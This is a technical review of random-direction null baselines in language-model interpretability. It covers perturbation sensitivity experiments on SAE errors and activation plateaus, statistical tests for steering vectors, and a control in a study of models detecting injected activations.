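The simplest way to match the size of perturbations in different directions is to give them equal Euclidean length. Lee and Heimersheim scale every direction to length one and multiply it by a step between 0 and 101, in a layer where two real activations are on average 82 apart. Reporting this average distance is good practice because a step length is hard to interpret without it.

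Adding a vector usually changes the length of the activation as well as its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim prevent this by rotating the activation $a$ towards the chosen direction:

$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\; \|a\|\, \frac{v_\perp}{\|v_\perp\|},$$

where $v_\perp$ is the part of $v$ perpendicular to $a$. The length stays at $\|a\|$ for every angle $\theta$, so two directions perturbed by the same angle differ only in where they point.

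Luo and colleagues argue that neither kind of matching is enough for steering. Two vectors of equal length can disturb the model's output by very different amounts, and the more disruptive vector may move the behaviour of interest simply because it moves everything. For a small step of length $c$ along $v$, the average KL divergence on unrelated prompts is approximately

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

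where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the output probabilities are in each direction. They adjust $c$ separately for every vector, real or random, until $\kappa$ is between 0.09 and 0.11. They search for $c$ using only the unrelated prompts, so the behaviour under study can't influence the choice.

Matching on KL divergence would be a mistake in a perturbation experiment on how sensitive the model is to a direction, because it equalizes the quantity being measured. Matching on length or angle is better for these experiments.

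A test of whether paired differences agree should compare the length of their average with the lengths of sign-flipped averages before scaling any of them to length one. Suppose 100 paired differences share a shift whose squared length is 4% of the total variance of one difference. Their average is then about 2.2 times as long as a typical sign-flipped average, and scaling both to length one would discard this evidence.

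### Counting the draws

For every null, the p-value is $p = (b+1)/(m+1)$, where $b$ is the number of the $m$ random draws that score at least as high as the observed direction. The added one counts the observed direction itself. If the null is true, the observed score is one more draw from the same process, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the $m+1$ scores. A tiny p-value against isotropic draws can therefore be computed correctly and still reject only the hypothesis that the direction was generated isotropically, which nobody believed.

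Correcting for tests against several nulls raises the smallest p-value that a given number of draws can reach. Luo and colleagues required significance at 0.01 against three kinds of random direction, with Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three. With their initial 100 draws, the smallest possible corrected value was $3/101$, or about 0.03, so no result could have reached significance. With 320 draws, it is $3/321$, or about 0.0093. Estimating a p-value near 0.01 to within about 10% requires about 10,000 draws, the number that Elsayed and colleagues used.

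Each draw should also go through the same selection steps as the real direction. If a researcher reports the best of 30 layers, the null distribution should consist of each random direction's score at its own best layer. With 30 independent layers, the smallest p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance 79% of the time. Real layers are strongly correlated, so the true figure is lower, but finding out how much lower requires running the selection on the random directions.

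### Can a null match too much?

A serious objection to data-matched nulls is that the covariance they match reflects what the model represents, so the high-variance directions may be the very features researchers are looking for. Lee and Heimersheim in effect accept this premise. If an activation is a fixed bias plus a sum of feature directions, as many researchers assume, the difference between any two activations is a combination of true features. A direction that fails to beat such combinations might still be a good feature.

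The effect can be large, as the earlier example of two round clusters with centres 20 apart in 1,000 dimensions shows. Suppose one cluster contains the activations with a concept, the other contains those without it, and each makes up half the sample. Covariance-matched directions then have a typical cosine of 0.30 with the line between the centres. If an independent estimate of the concept's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with that line, this cosine is less than two standard deviations from zero under the covariance-matched null, but about 16 under a null based on the variation within the clusters.

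Sign flipping has the problem in a purer form. For a steering vector in Qwen3-14B, Luo and colleagues measured its cosines with 320 sign-flipped directions, and a quarter of them exceeded 0.5. To first order, the standard deviation of these cosines is

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i\cdot u)^2}{\sum_i \|d_i\|^2}},$$

where $u$ is the direction of the average difference. $A^2$ is the fraction of the differences' squared length that lies along $u$. For this vector $A$ was 0.61, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.58. Across 21 combinations of prompts, layers and models, all from the Qwen family, $A$ ranged from 0.42 to 0.98. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so writing more prompts doesn't help.

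The better the pairs agree, the larger $A$ is, and the harder it is to tell the real direction from the flipped ones. If all the differences were identical, every flipped average (apart from those that cancel completely) would point in the real direction or its opposite. After scaling, about half the random draws would equal the real vector, so a perfect concept direction would have a p-value of about one half.

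Luo and colleagues reply that this overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value, which depends only on whether the signs are exchangeable under the null, but it does limit which alternatives the test can detect. A direction that fails against sign flips may still contain the concept, because many of the directions it failed to beat contained it too. They recommend reporting the cosines between the random directions and the observed one, so that readers can judge how much of the target is present in the null. This requires no further runs of the model.

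We can also reduce the overlap by taking $S$ from general text, where any one concept is usually rare. This is safer than using the contrastive prompts themselves. In the two-cluster example, the typical cosine falls from 0.30 to 0.07 if only 1% of the sample has the concept. We can also compute the covariance inside each labelled group and average the results, which removes the separation between the groups entirely. For sign flips, we can make exactly half the signs negative, so that a shift common to all pairs cancels. Luo and colleagues did this in a later experiment, with eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. But the real labelling, with every sign positive, is then no longer a possible draw, so the ranking argument for the p-value doesn't strictly apply.

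None of these remedies can determine whether a high-variance direction is a feature or a nuisance, since the covariance looks the same in both cases. Luo and colleagues also compared their steering vector with random directions inside the top eight principal components, and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.34. If the vector lay entirely inside those components, the standard deviation would be $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$, so roughly 90% of the vector's squared length must lie in them. The concept may have created some of that variance, or the vector may have picked up variation unrelated to the concept.

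Over-matching can hide a real effect but is unlikely to create a false one, so it is a poor reason to go back to isotropic draws when claiming a discovery. It does weaken negative results, so before concluding from a matched null that an effect is absent, we should plant an effect of known size in the same data and check that the test can find it.

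## Perturbation experiments: how the baseline changes apparent sensitivity

In 2024, experiments on GPT-2 showed that a published result can depend heavily on its random baseline. Sparse autoencoder errors seemed surprisingly harmful compared with isotropic noise, but the harm was much less surprising when compared with the effect of data-matched random directions. In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim introduced a measurement that gives almost the same result for isotropic and data-matched random directions.

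In all of these experiments, a direction counts as sensitive if a small step along it moves the model's output a lot.

### Sparse autoencoder errors against isotropic noise

An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly. To find out how much the error matters, Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point as far from it as the reconstruction was, drawing the direction from an isotropic distribution. Over 2 million tokens, the average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the SAE reconstruction as for the random point, depending on the layer. He called the errors pathological because they seemed to change the model's predictions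 unusually strongly for errors of their size.

Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the gap between SAE errors and random noise. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but rescaling the original activation to the length of its reconstruction gave a KL divergence of almost zero. SAE errors are also correlated from token to token, unlike random noise, so they might compound. But when he replaced the activation of a single token, the KL divergence at that token was still more than twice as large for the SAE reconstruction as for random noise.

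The baseline was first on his own list of remaining hypotheses. Suppose that activations use only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the other 500 barely affect the model's output. An isotropic step then has half its squared length in dimensions that barely matter. For small steps, KL divergence is proportional to squared length, so an equally long step inside the 500 useful dimensions produces twice the divergence. By the same arithmetic, we would see ratios of 2.2 and 4.5 if GPT-2's output were equally sensitive to about 350 or 170 of its 768 dimensions, respectively, and insensitive to the rest.

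In general, the effect of matching the covariance depends on how sensitivity and variance are related. The KL divergence for a small step along $v$ is proportional to $v^\top F v$, where $F$ is again the Fisher information matrix. The average of $v^\top F v$ is $\operatorname{tr}F/d$ over isotropic directions and about $\operatorname{tr}(F\Sigma)/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ over covariance-matched ones. The ratio of the covariance-matched average to the isotropic one is

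$$\frac{d\,\operatorname{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\operatorname{tr}F\,\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}.$$

This ratio exceeds 1 only if the model tends to be more sensitive along the directions in which its activations vary more. The earlier cloud has variance 100 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 999. If the model is ten times as sensitive along the long axis as along any other, the ratio is 1.8. If it is insensitive to the long axis, as GPT-2's final layer almost is to some rogue dimensions, the ratio is 0.91, and the covariance-matched baseline is slightly weaker than the isotropic one. So we have to run the experiment to find out which baseline is stronger, because anisotropy alone doesn't determine it.

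One commenter on Gurnee's post suggested a more favourable reading of his result, in which a model ignores small changes spread over many features but responds to changes concentrated in a few. If the SAE had learned the model's true feature directions, its errors would be concentrated in this way and would do more damage than random noise. Gurnee replied that the SAE's KL divergence should then always be far above the random values, but when he had compared the SAE reconstruction with 500 random points for individual tokens, many reconstructions were close to the random average and many others were far worse.

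### Activation plateaus

The commenter's idea comes from theories of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature interferes slightly with others. A model that computes with such features needs some form of error correction to stop the interference from building up.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested two predictions of this theory. The first was that real activations should tolerate small perturbations. They rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 small towards random targets and measured the KL divergence of the output. When they started from a real activation, the output hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat region is called an activation plateau. When they started from a synthetic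 activation, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, the output began to change immediately.

Since the synthetic activations had the right mean and covariance, the offset and unequal variances can't explain the plateau, but other properties still might. For example, real activations form clusters, and a synthetic activation could fall in a gap between them, where the model has never had to process activations. Heimersheim similarly warns that the result may only mean GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike its own.

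In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and gradually moved the last token's activation from one to the other in GPT-2 Large. For some pairs the output changed steadily. For others it stayed close to the first prompt's output, switched quickly partway along, and then stayed close to the second's, forming two plateaus. The switch was sharper when there were more layers between the perturbation and the measurement. Holding the outputs of the feed-forward networks fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect.

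A plateau complicates the comparison of baselines because the small-step formula applies only to the flat part of the plateau. Two directions can have equally little effect at one step length but very different effects at a longer one, if only one of the longer steps reaches the plateau's edge.

### Steps towards real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel also predicted that a step concentrated in a few features would leave the plateau sooner than a step of the same size spread over many. They had no list of true features, so they used the direction from the starting activation towards another real activation. If activations are sums of features, this direction combines at most a few hundred of them. They compared it with the direction towards a covariance-matched synthetic activation. They had already found that the model was far less sensitive to steps in isotropic random directions than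 to steps in either of these.

The steps towards real activations changed the output sooner. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with 1,000 perturbations of each kind. They moved in steps of 0.5 and recorded the step at which the model's last-layer activation was changing fastest. The average was step 41 for real targets and step 52 for synthetic ones. Both had standard deviations of about 10, so the distributions overlap considerably, but the difference between the averages is clear.

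The problem here was the flaw described earlier, not the isotropic baseline, since both groups matched the mean and covariance. A step from one activation towards another also removes part of the first, so halfway to the target, half of what distinguishes the original activation from the average is gone.

### Five directions compared

Lee and Heimersheim separated these effects by perturbing GPT-2 small along five kinds of direction:

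| Direction | How it is formed | Removes part of the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Random direction with no preferred axis | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | Synthetic activation minus the original | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | One synthetic activation minus another | No |
| Real difference | Real activation minus the original | Yes |
| Real mixture | One real activation minus another | No |

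They perturbed the activations entering layer 6 at every token position. For each kind of direction, they plotted the KL divergence, averaged over all 2 million or so tokens, against step length.

Directions that remove part of the original activation changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures, for both real and synthetic activations. Lee and Heimersheim relate this to Jack Lindsey's earlier finding at Anthropic that deleting an SAE feature from an activation has a much larger effect than doubling it. In their additional tests at layer 2, the size of the gap depended on the measure. It was clear in the KL divergence but minimal in the distance between last-layer activations.

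The covariance-matched mixture had a larger effect than isotropic noise, so at this layer GPT-2 is on average more sensitive along the directions in which its activations vary. Isotropic noise is therefore too weak a control. The real mixture had almost the same effect as the covariance-matched mixture, so real differences had no larger effect than synthetic ones once neither included the original activation.

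In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report saying that he was "less confident" in the sensitive-directions result and that the baseline effects might explain most of it. This partial retraction doesn't cover the plateaus, where the experiments applied the same kind of step to both starting points.

Removing the original activation can't fully explain why real differences had a larger effect than covariance-matched ones, because both remove the same amount of it on average. Switching to mixtures also changes where the path leads. A path towards a real activation ends at a point the model produces for some other text, so it may cross from one plateau to another, as in Shinkle and Heimersheim's experiments. Paths along the other directions don't lead to such a point. Giglemiani and colleagues' numbers fit this account. Forty-one steps of 0.5 cover a distance of about 20,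 roughly half the average distance of 40 to the target, and a boundary between two plateaus could well lie near the middle. If so, the original result was about pairs of points and gave little evidence about whether the directions between them were special.

### SAE errors and features after the correction

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison and added the two mixtures. They confirmed that the SAE reconstruction changes the output far more than isotropic noise at the same distance. But both mixtures generally had effects much closer to the SAE reconstruction's. At layer 6, the covariance-matched mixture and the SAE reconstruction produced nearly the same KL divergence, across SAEs with a wide range of sparsity.

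At that layer, the size of the errors' effect is therefore typical of a step in a direction along which activations vary, rather than pathological. The reconstructions still damage the predictions just as much, but the damage need not come from a special defect in the SAE. Its errors can do more harm than isotropic noise simply because they lie mostly in such directions, as we would expect when an SAE reconstructs real activations.

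The agreement was not as good at every layer. Lee and Heimersheim leave open whether the remaining differences come from the baseline, the SAEs or peculiarities of particular layers. All three are plausible. The baseline matches the covariance of the activations, but an SAE's errors may have a different covariance. Drawing random directions with the errors' covariance would test whether this mismatch matters. If those directions were as harmful as the errors, the covariance would be enough to explain the errors' average effect.

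The choice of baseline also affects what we conclude about SAE features. Every group of features that Lee and Heimersheim tested had a larger effect than isotropic noise, but compared with the covariance-matched mixture, some groups had a larger effect and others a smaller one. Features from sparser SAEs, which use fewer features per activation, had consistently larger effects. This might mean that sparser SAEs find directions that matter more to the model's computation. Lee and Heimersheim also suggest a less interesting explanation, that the sparser SAEs' features are more closely aligned with the top principal components. Comparing features whose directions carry the same share of the variance, $v^\top\Sigma v/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, would help to decide between these explanations.

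End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output as well as reconstruct the activation. In the closest comparison, which used SAEs of similar sparsity, features from the basic end-to-end version had the smallest effect of the three types tested, although we might expect this training to give them an unusually large one. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these features are more isotropic. An end-to-end SAE's reconstruction can be far from the original activation and still leave the output almost unchanged, provided that its errors point in directions the model is insensitive to. When Lee and Heimersheim extended those errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply.

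All of these comparisons use averages over tokens. When Lee and Heimersheim looked at individual curves, the mixtures usually had more effect than isotropic noise, but the pattern was less clear. The theory is about where the plateau ends, and averaging could hide a difference there.

### A conflicting result from gradients

In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) measured the slope of GPT-2's prediction loss along different directions instead of taking a step of finite length. From layer 3 onwards, the average absolute slope was significantly higher along differences between real activations than along either isotropic or covariance-matched directions. This contrasts with findings that real and covariance-matched differences have equally large effects.

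A short calculation limits the possible explanations. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at some activation, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two other activations drawn independently of it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot(y_1-y_2))^2\big] = 2\,g^\top\Sigma g.$$

Only the covariance appears on the right-hand side, so clusters and heavy tails don't affect the mean squared slope. Before scaling, real and covariance-matched differences therefore have the same mean squared slope. Their average absolute slopes can still differ, but not by much in the direction that Olmo and colleagues found. For normally distributed slopes, the average absolute slope is about 80% of the root mean square. It can't exceed 100% for any distribution, so changing the distribution's shape can raise it by at most about a quarter.

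A larger gap would have to come from how the directions were sampled or scaled. The first token could be one cause, because its massive activations can align many covariance-matched directions, but few real differences, with a single coordinate. If the loss is insensitive to that coordinate, the real differences would then have higher slopes after scaling to length one. Repeating the comparison without the first tokens would show whether this matters. Taking pairs from the same text as the gradient would also break the assumption of independence.

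The two experiments also measure different things, so both results could be correct. The slope is measured at the start of a path, where a plateau is flattest, while Lee and Heimersheim's steps extend beyond the average distance between activations.

### The plateau-breaking angle

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether two candidate features are more sensitive than mixtures of the two, rather than whether a candidate feature is more sensitive than a random direction.

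They rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation for which this distance exceeds a threshold. To reduce noise, they took the median response over 30 short pieces of web text. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses, so that both responses were certain to reach it.

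The first attempt used a single threshold based on isotropic random directions, which failed because some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost at once. With KL divergence as the response, sensitivity varied across directions by a factor of up to about 70.

Next they mixed two directions, after making them perpendicular to each other and to the activation. The mixing angle $\varphi$ runs from 0 degrees (only the first direction) to 90 degrees (only the second). Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions, and $\alpha(\varphi)$ that of a mixture. Each mixture then has two scaled coordinates,

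$$X=\frac{\cos\varphi\,\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_1},\qquad Y=\frac{\sin\varphi\,\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_2}.$$

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the edge of the plateau with the equation $X^p+Y^p=1$ and fit the exponent $p$ to the measurements.

With $p = 2$, the edge of the plateau is an ellipse. If the two pure directions are equally sensitive, so is every mixture. With a larger $p$, the edge bulges outwards between the two directions, and mixtures have to go further to break the plateau. As $p$ grows without limit, the edge becomes a rectangle and each direction has its own threshold, independent of the other. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, solving the equation gives

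$$\sin\alpha(45^\circ) = 2^{\frac12-\frac1p}\,\sin\alpha_1.$$

The last column of the table below converts each mean exponent into the extra distance such a mixture needs. MELBO, an unsupervised method by Mack and Turner, searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ | Extra distance for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
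| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

These values are for Gemma-2-9B. The contrastive directions cover 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The evidence is strongest for the contrastive directions and weakest for MELBO, whose interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the interval for random differences. The effect is small even for the contrastive directions, at about 6% of the distance, but the fitted curves are typically within 2% of the measured points.

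The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and many changes to the procedure, including different layers, thresholds and measures of the response.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used only pairs of contrastive directions with a cosine below 0.1, because making two similar directions perpendicular would distort them. This excluded 210 of the 528 possible pairs. Some of the similarity comes from the prompts, since all ten natural-language directions share the same English reference set.

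### Why the two random baselines agree

Isotropic and random-difference directions had clearly different effects in the earlier experiments, but here their exponents are nearly equal, at 2.03 and 2.05, because the equation divides each direction's contribution by its own plateau-breaking angle. A random-difference direction may well break the plateau sooner than an isotropic one, because it points where activations vary. That would make $\alpha_1$ smaller and move the edge of the plateau closer along that axis, but it wouldn't change the shape of the edge after scaling.

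Suppose the response depends on a perturbation $v$ only through a quadratic form $v^\top A v$, where $A$ is any matrix of sensitivities. The edge of the plateau is then an ellipsoid, and any flat slice through its centre is an ellipse. Uneven sensitivity stretches the ellipse, and the scaling removes the stretch. The result for principal components supports this. They include the directions with the most variance, so if high variance were enough to raise $p$, they should have had the highest exponents.

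The scaling doesn't remove a tilt. If the two directions interact, a quadratic response gives a scaled edge of

$$X^2 + Y^2 + 2\rho XY = 1,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the scaled coordinates and $\rho$ measures the interaction. Between the two directions, a negative $\rho$ looks much like an exponent above 2. A value of −0.11 is enough to make an equal mixture go 6% further. For random directions, positive and negative tilts are equally likely, since the sign of each direction is arbitrary. They might raise the mean exponent slightly, but not the median. The signs of contrastive directions are fixed by their labels, so they could in principle tilt the same way, although it's not obvious why such varied concepts would. Reversing one direction in each pair would be a direct check, because it changes the sign of $\rho$ but leaves a true exponent unchanged.

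One alternative to finding a better null is to design a statistic in which uneven spread cancels out. The random-difference directions are still useful for testing whether the cancellation works.

### What the exponent implies about features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret $p > 2$ as evidence of error correction that protects features. A quadratic response can't provide such error correction under superposition. The matrix $A$ has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, so it can't make many more than $d$ directions more sensitive than their surroundings. Even with fewer features than dimensions, it can't make every feature more sensitive than every mixture. If the eigenvalues differ, some mixture of the most sensitive features will be more sensitive than the least sensitive feature, and if they are equal, no direction is more sensitive than any other.

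They also checked that the exponent falls as directions move away from the candidate features. When they gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the median fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. They saw the same pattern in a small artificial network that removes noise from its inputs and whose true features are known. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features, 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them, and fell towards 2 with further rotation. They therefore suggest that 2.3 in language models is a lower bound, and that better estimates of the features would give higher values. That is possible, but the artificial network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, and they put little weight on its exact numbers.

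The result is also compatible with other explanations of plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention that models may have learned to be robust, with broad regions of activation space leading to the same output. Another possibility is that real activations lie near a curved surface of lower dimension, and that later layers push slightly displaced activations back towards it. Neither explanation requires a fixed set of feature directions, but each would still have to account for the higher exponents of contrastive directions compared with random differences.

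A direction with an exponent near 2 may still be related to features. Random differences may be mixtures of many features, and the theory predicts that the model suppresses such mixtures. This makes random differences a good control for the exponent.

In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximize the exponent $p$, and found some with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that $p > 2$ is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

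## Steering experiments: which random vector is a fair control

A steering vector that makes a model less sycophantic may do so for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. Adding any vector of the same size might have the same effect. So might adding any vector that points in a direction along which activations normally vary a lot, if later layers are more sensitive to such directions. The effect could also come from how researchers estimated the vector, for example from a difference in wording between the two prompts in every pair.

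A random vector can rule out one of these explanations only if it shares the property of the steering vector that the explanation is based on. A Gaussian vector of equal length shares only the length. Covariance-matched and random-difference directions also match the spread of the activations, and sign-flipped differences come from the same prompt pairs as the steering vector.

The choice of random vector can matter a lot. Let $g$ be the direction in activation space that raises a behaviour score fastest. A small step of fixed length along $v$ changes the score in proportion to the cosine between $v$ and $g$. By the earlier formulas, the typical size of this cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$ if $v$ is isotropic, and the square root of $g$'s share of the variance if $v$ is covariance-matched. If 1% of the variance in a 5,000-dimensional model lies along $g$, the covariance-matched control typically changes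 the score about seven times as much as the isotropic one. If activations hardly vary along $g$, it changes the score less than the isotropic one.

### An early test on GPT-2-XL

Equal-length Gaussian controls go back at least to Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They made each steering vector by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "Calm" from "Anger", and added it to GPT-2-XL's activations. They then drew a Gaussian vector and scaled it to match the anger vector's length at each token position. This random vector had little visible effect on the text. When they multiplied it by ten, the strength at which the anger vector works, it changed the text noticeably but left it about as coherent as before.

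Turner and colleagues also ran dozens of prompts and measured how far each vector moved the next-token probabilities. The random vector moved them more than the anger vector did, so matching the vectors' lengths did not match their effects on the output. They suggest that the anger vector has more targeted effects. That is plausible, but much of the anger vector's length could also lie in directions that barely affect the output, such as a rogue dimension.

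The same appendix includes a rough control made from real activations, the activations for the random string "fdsajl; fs" minus those for spaces. Scaled to a similar norm, this vector disrupted the text, although the Gaussian vector had not. A single string doesn't provide a null distribution, but the result suggests that a vector made from real activations can behave very differently from a Gaussian vector of similar norm.

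### One steering vector against three nulls

Luo and colleagues compared a single steering vector with three kinds of random vector. The steering vector was contrastive and was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They added it at layer 28 and measured how far it shifted the model's preference between two fixed answers on 128 test items, in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). Two of the nulls were the isotropic directions and the sign-flipped averages described earlier. The other consisted of random directions inside the top eight principal components of the activations,

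$$v_{\text{PCA}}=\frac{U_8\,a}{\|U_8\,a\|},$$

where the columns of $U_8$ are the eight components and $a$ contains eight independent standard normal numbers. All the vectors, real and random, were matched on KL divergence instead of length.

The PCA null only approximates a covariance-matched control. It weights the eight largest components equally and omits the rest, while a covariance-matched draw weights every component by its standard deviation.

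The steering vector shifted the preference by 4.23 logits on average:

| Null | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the steering vector | Corrected p-value | Draws with cosine above 0.5 to the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Top eight components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

At the 0.01 level that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance, the steering vector passed against the first two nulls and failed against sign flips. The margin looks much more comfortable against the isotropic null, where the 95th percentile of the random effects is 56% of the steering vector's effect, compared with 91% and 97% for the other two nulls. The failure was narrow, since the vector would have passed if two draws had exceeded its effect instead of four. At the usual 0.05 level, it passes against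 all three nulls.

It did much worse on a second requirement, which concerned the items it helped least. The seventh-lowest of its 128 effects was −1.5 logits, so it pushed the model the wrong way on some items. It failed against every null, including the isotropic one (p ≥ 0.79). Luo and colleagues caution that they don't know how often this test would detect a real effect.

The isotropic vectors also shifted the preference by 1.12 logits on average, about a quarter of the steering vector's effect. Isotropic sampling produces $v$ and $-v$ equally often, so any effect that reverses with the vector would average to zero. The average shift must therefore come from an effect that doesn't depend on the sign, as if disturbing the model by this amount tended to favour one answer.

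Reversing the steering vector is a good way to check whether this generic shift explains its effect. The original vector moved the preference by 4.23 logits, and the reversed vector moved it by −3.90. The part of the effect that depends on the sign is half the difference between these, or 4.07 logits. The remainder is half their sum, only 0.17 logits, so generic disturbance explains very little of the vector's effect.

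### What the overlap does to the test

The four sign-flipped vectors that had a larger effect than the steering vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Across all sign-flipped vectors, the rank correlation between effect and cosine with the steering vector was 0.94. In the three nulls combined, vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the steering vector's effect, rising to 85% at 0.5 and 97% at 0.9.

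Matching on KL divergence probably makes these partial copies stronger. Suppose a random vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the steering vector, and the rest of it points where the output is insensitive. At equal length, it would add 30% of the steering vector. To reach the same KL divergence, it has to be scaled up by a factor of $1/0.3$, so it adds the full steering vector plus a component that barely affects the output. Real vectors fall between these extremes. Part of the 73% is the generic shift, since vectors with a cosine near zero already had 29% of the effect.

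About 15 of the 320 sign-flipped vectors had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the steering vector. To pass at the 0.01 level, the steering vector had to outperform at least 318 of the 320, including nearly all of these near-copies. The p-value is still valid if the signs are exchangeable, but this requirement is much stronger than reflecting the concept, so failing the test is weak evidence that the concept is missing.

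Luo and colleagues checked the sensitivity of the nulls by constructing vectors with a chosen cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score and an otherwise random direction. The real steering vector has a cosine of 0.15 with this gradient. Constructed vectors with the same cosine had an average effect of 3.94 logits, nearly as large as the real one, but didn't reliably exceed the 95th percentiles of all three nulls, so the comparison can miss a real and sizeable effect. Only vectors with a cosine of 0.20 reliably exceeded all three.

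Some steering vectors do pass these tests. In a later study, Luo and colleagues used 512 test items and 999 draws from each null, with the balanced sign flips described earlier. They tested a vector for continuing English text in French and one for reducing toxicity, each in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Every combination except toxicity in Qwen3-14B passed against every null, on both the average effect and the least-helped items. All three passing combinations failed a sensitivity analysis that allowed a small departure from exchangeable signs, so their passes depend on carefully balanced prompt pairs.

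### When the vector has the wrong label

Even a vector that beats every random control may encode something other than the intended concept. For instance, a vector for correcting mistaken users might make the model disagree with users whether or not they are mistaken. To test this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who is wrong and one with a user who is right. They used two models and two scoring methods. In all four combinations, the vector raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result a steering paper would normally report. In three of them, it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right.

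The remaining combination was Qwen3-14B, scored on complete answer choices. Its corrected p-values were 0.009 against isotropic vectors, 0.050 against the top eight components and 0.081 against sign flips. At the 0.01 level, the vector therefore passed the isotropic test but failed both data-based ones.

The results differed when people rated free-form answers. When the user was mistaken, steering raised the share of factually correct answers by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but by less than 2 in Qwen3-14B. A logit shift that exceeds the one from a random control may therefore have little effect on what the model writes.

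### Random injections and introspection

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a Gaussian control in a study of whether a model can report a change to its own activations. Each prompt lists ten labelled tokens. They add a vector to the activation at one of these tokens, or at none, and the model has to name the position or answer "none".

Their concept vectors start from the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word. They subtract the average of such activations over the English vocabulary, scale the result to length one, and then multiply it by three to six times the length of the activation it is added to. For the control, they injected 600 Gaussian directions at the same strength, in 180,000 trials per model. With the digits 0 to 9 as labels, the results were:

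| Model | Concept vector, correct position | Random vector, correct position | Random vector, any position | Correct when a position is named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.84% | 3.4% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.71% | 24.9% | 27% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0% | 4.6% | 0% |

The models named a position about as often after a random injection as with no injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what was injected, not merely to the presence of an injection.

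The control supports part of this conclusion. The models usually don't report a random vector several times as long as the activation, so size alone doesn't explain their accuracy for concepts. But random injections do affect which position the models name. We computed the last column of the table by dividing the third by the fourth. Because the injections are spread evenly over the ten positions, that column should be 10% if the named position were unrelated to the injection. It is about 25% in Qwen and Llama and zero in Gemma, both far from 10%. The rates without any injection come from only 30 prompts (one false report in Qwen, nine in Llama and two in Gemma), so they are too imprecise to rule out a small change in how often the models name a position.

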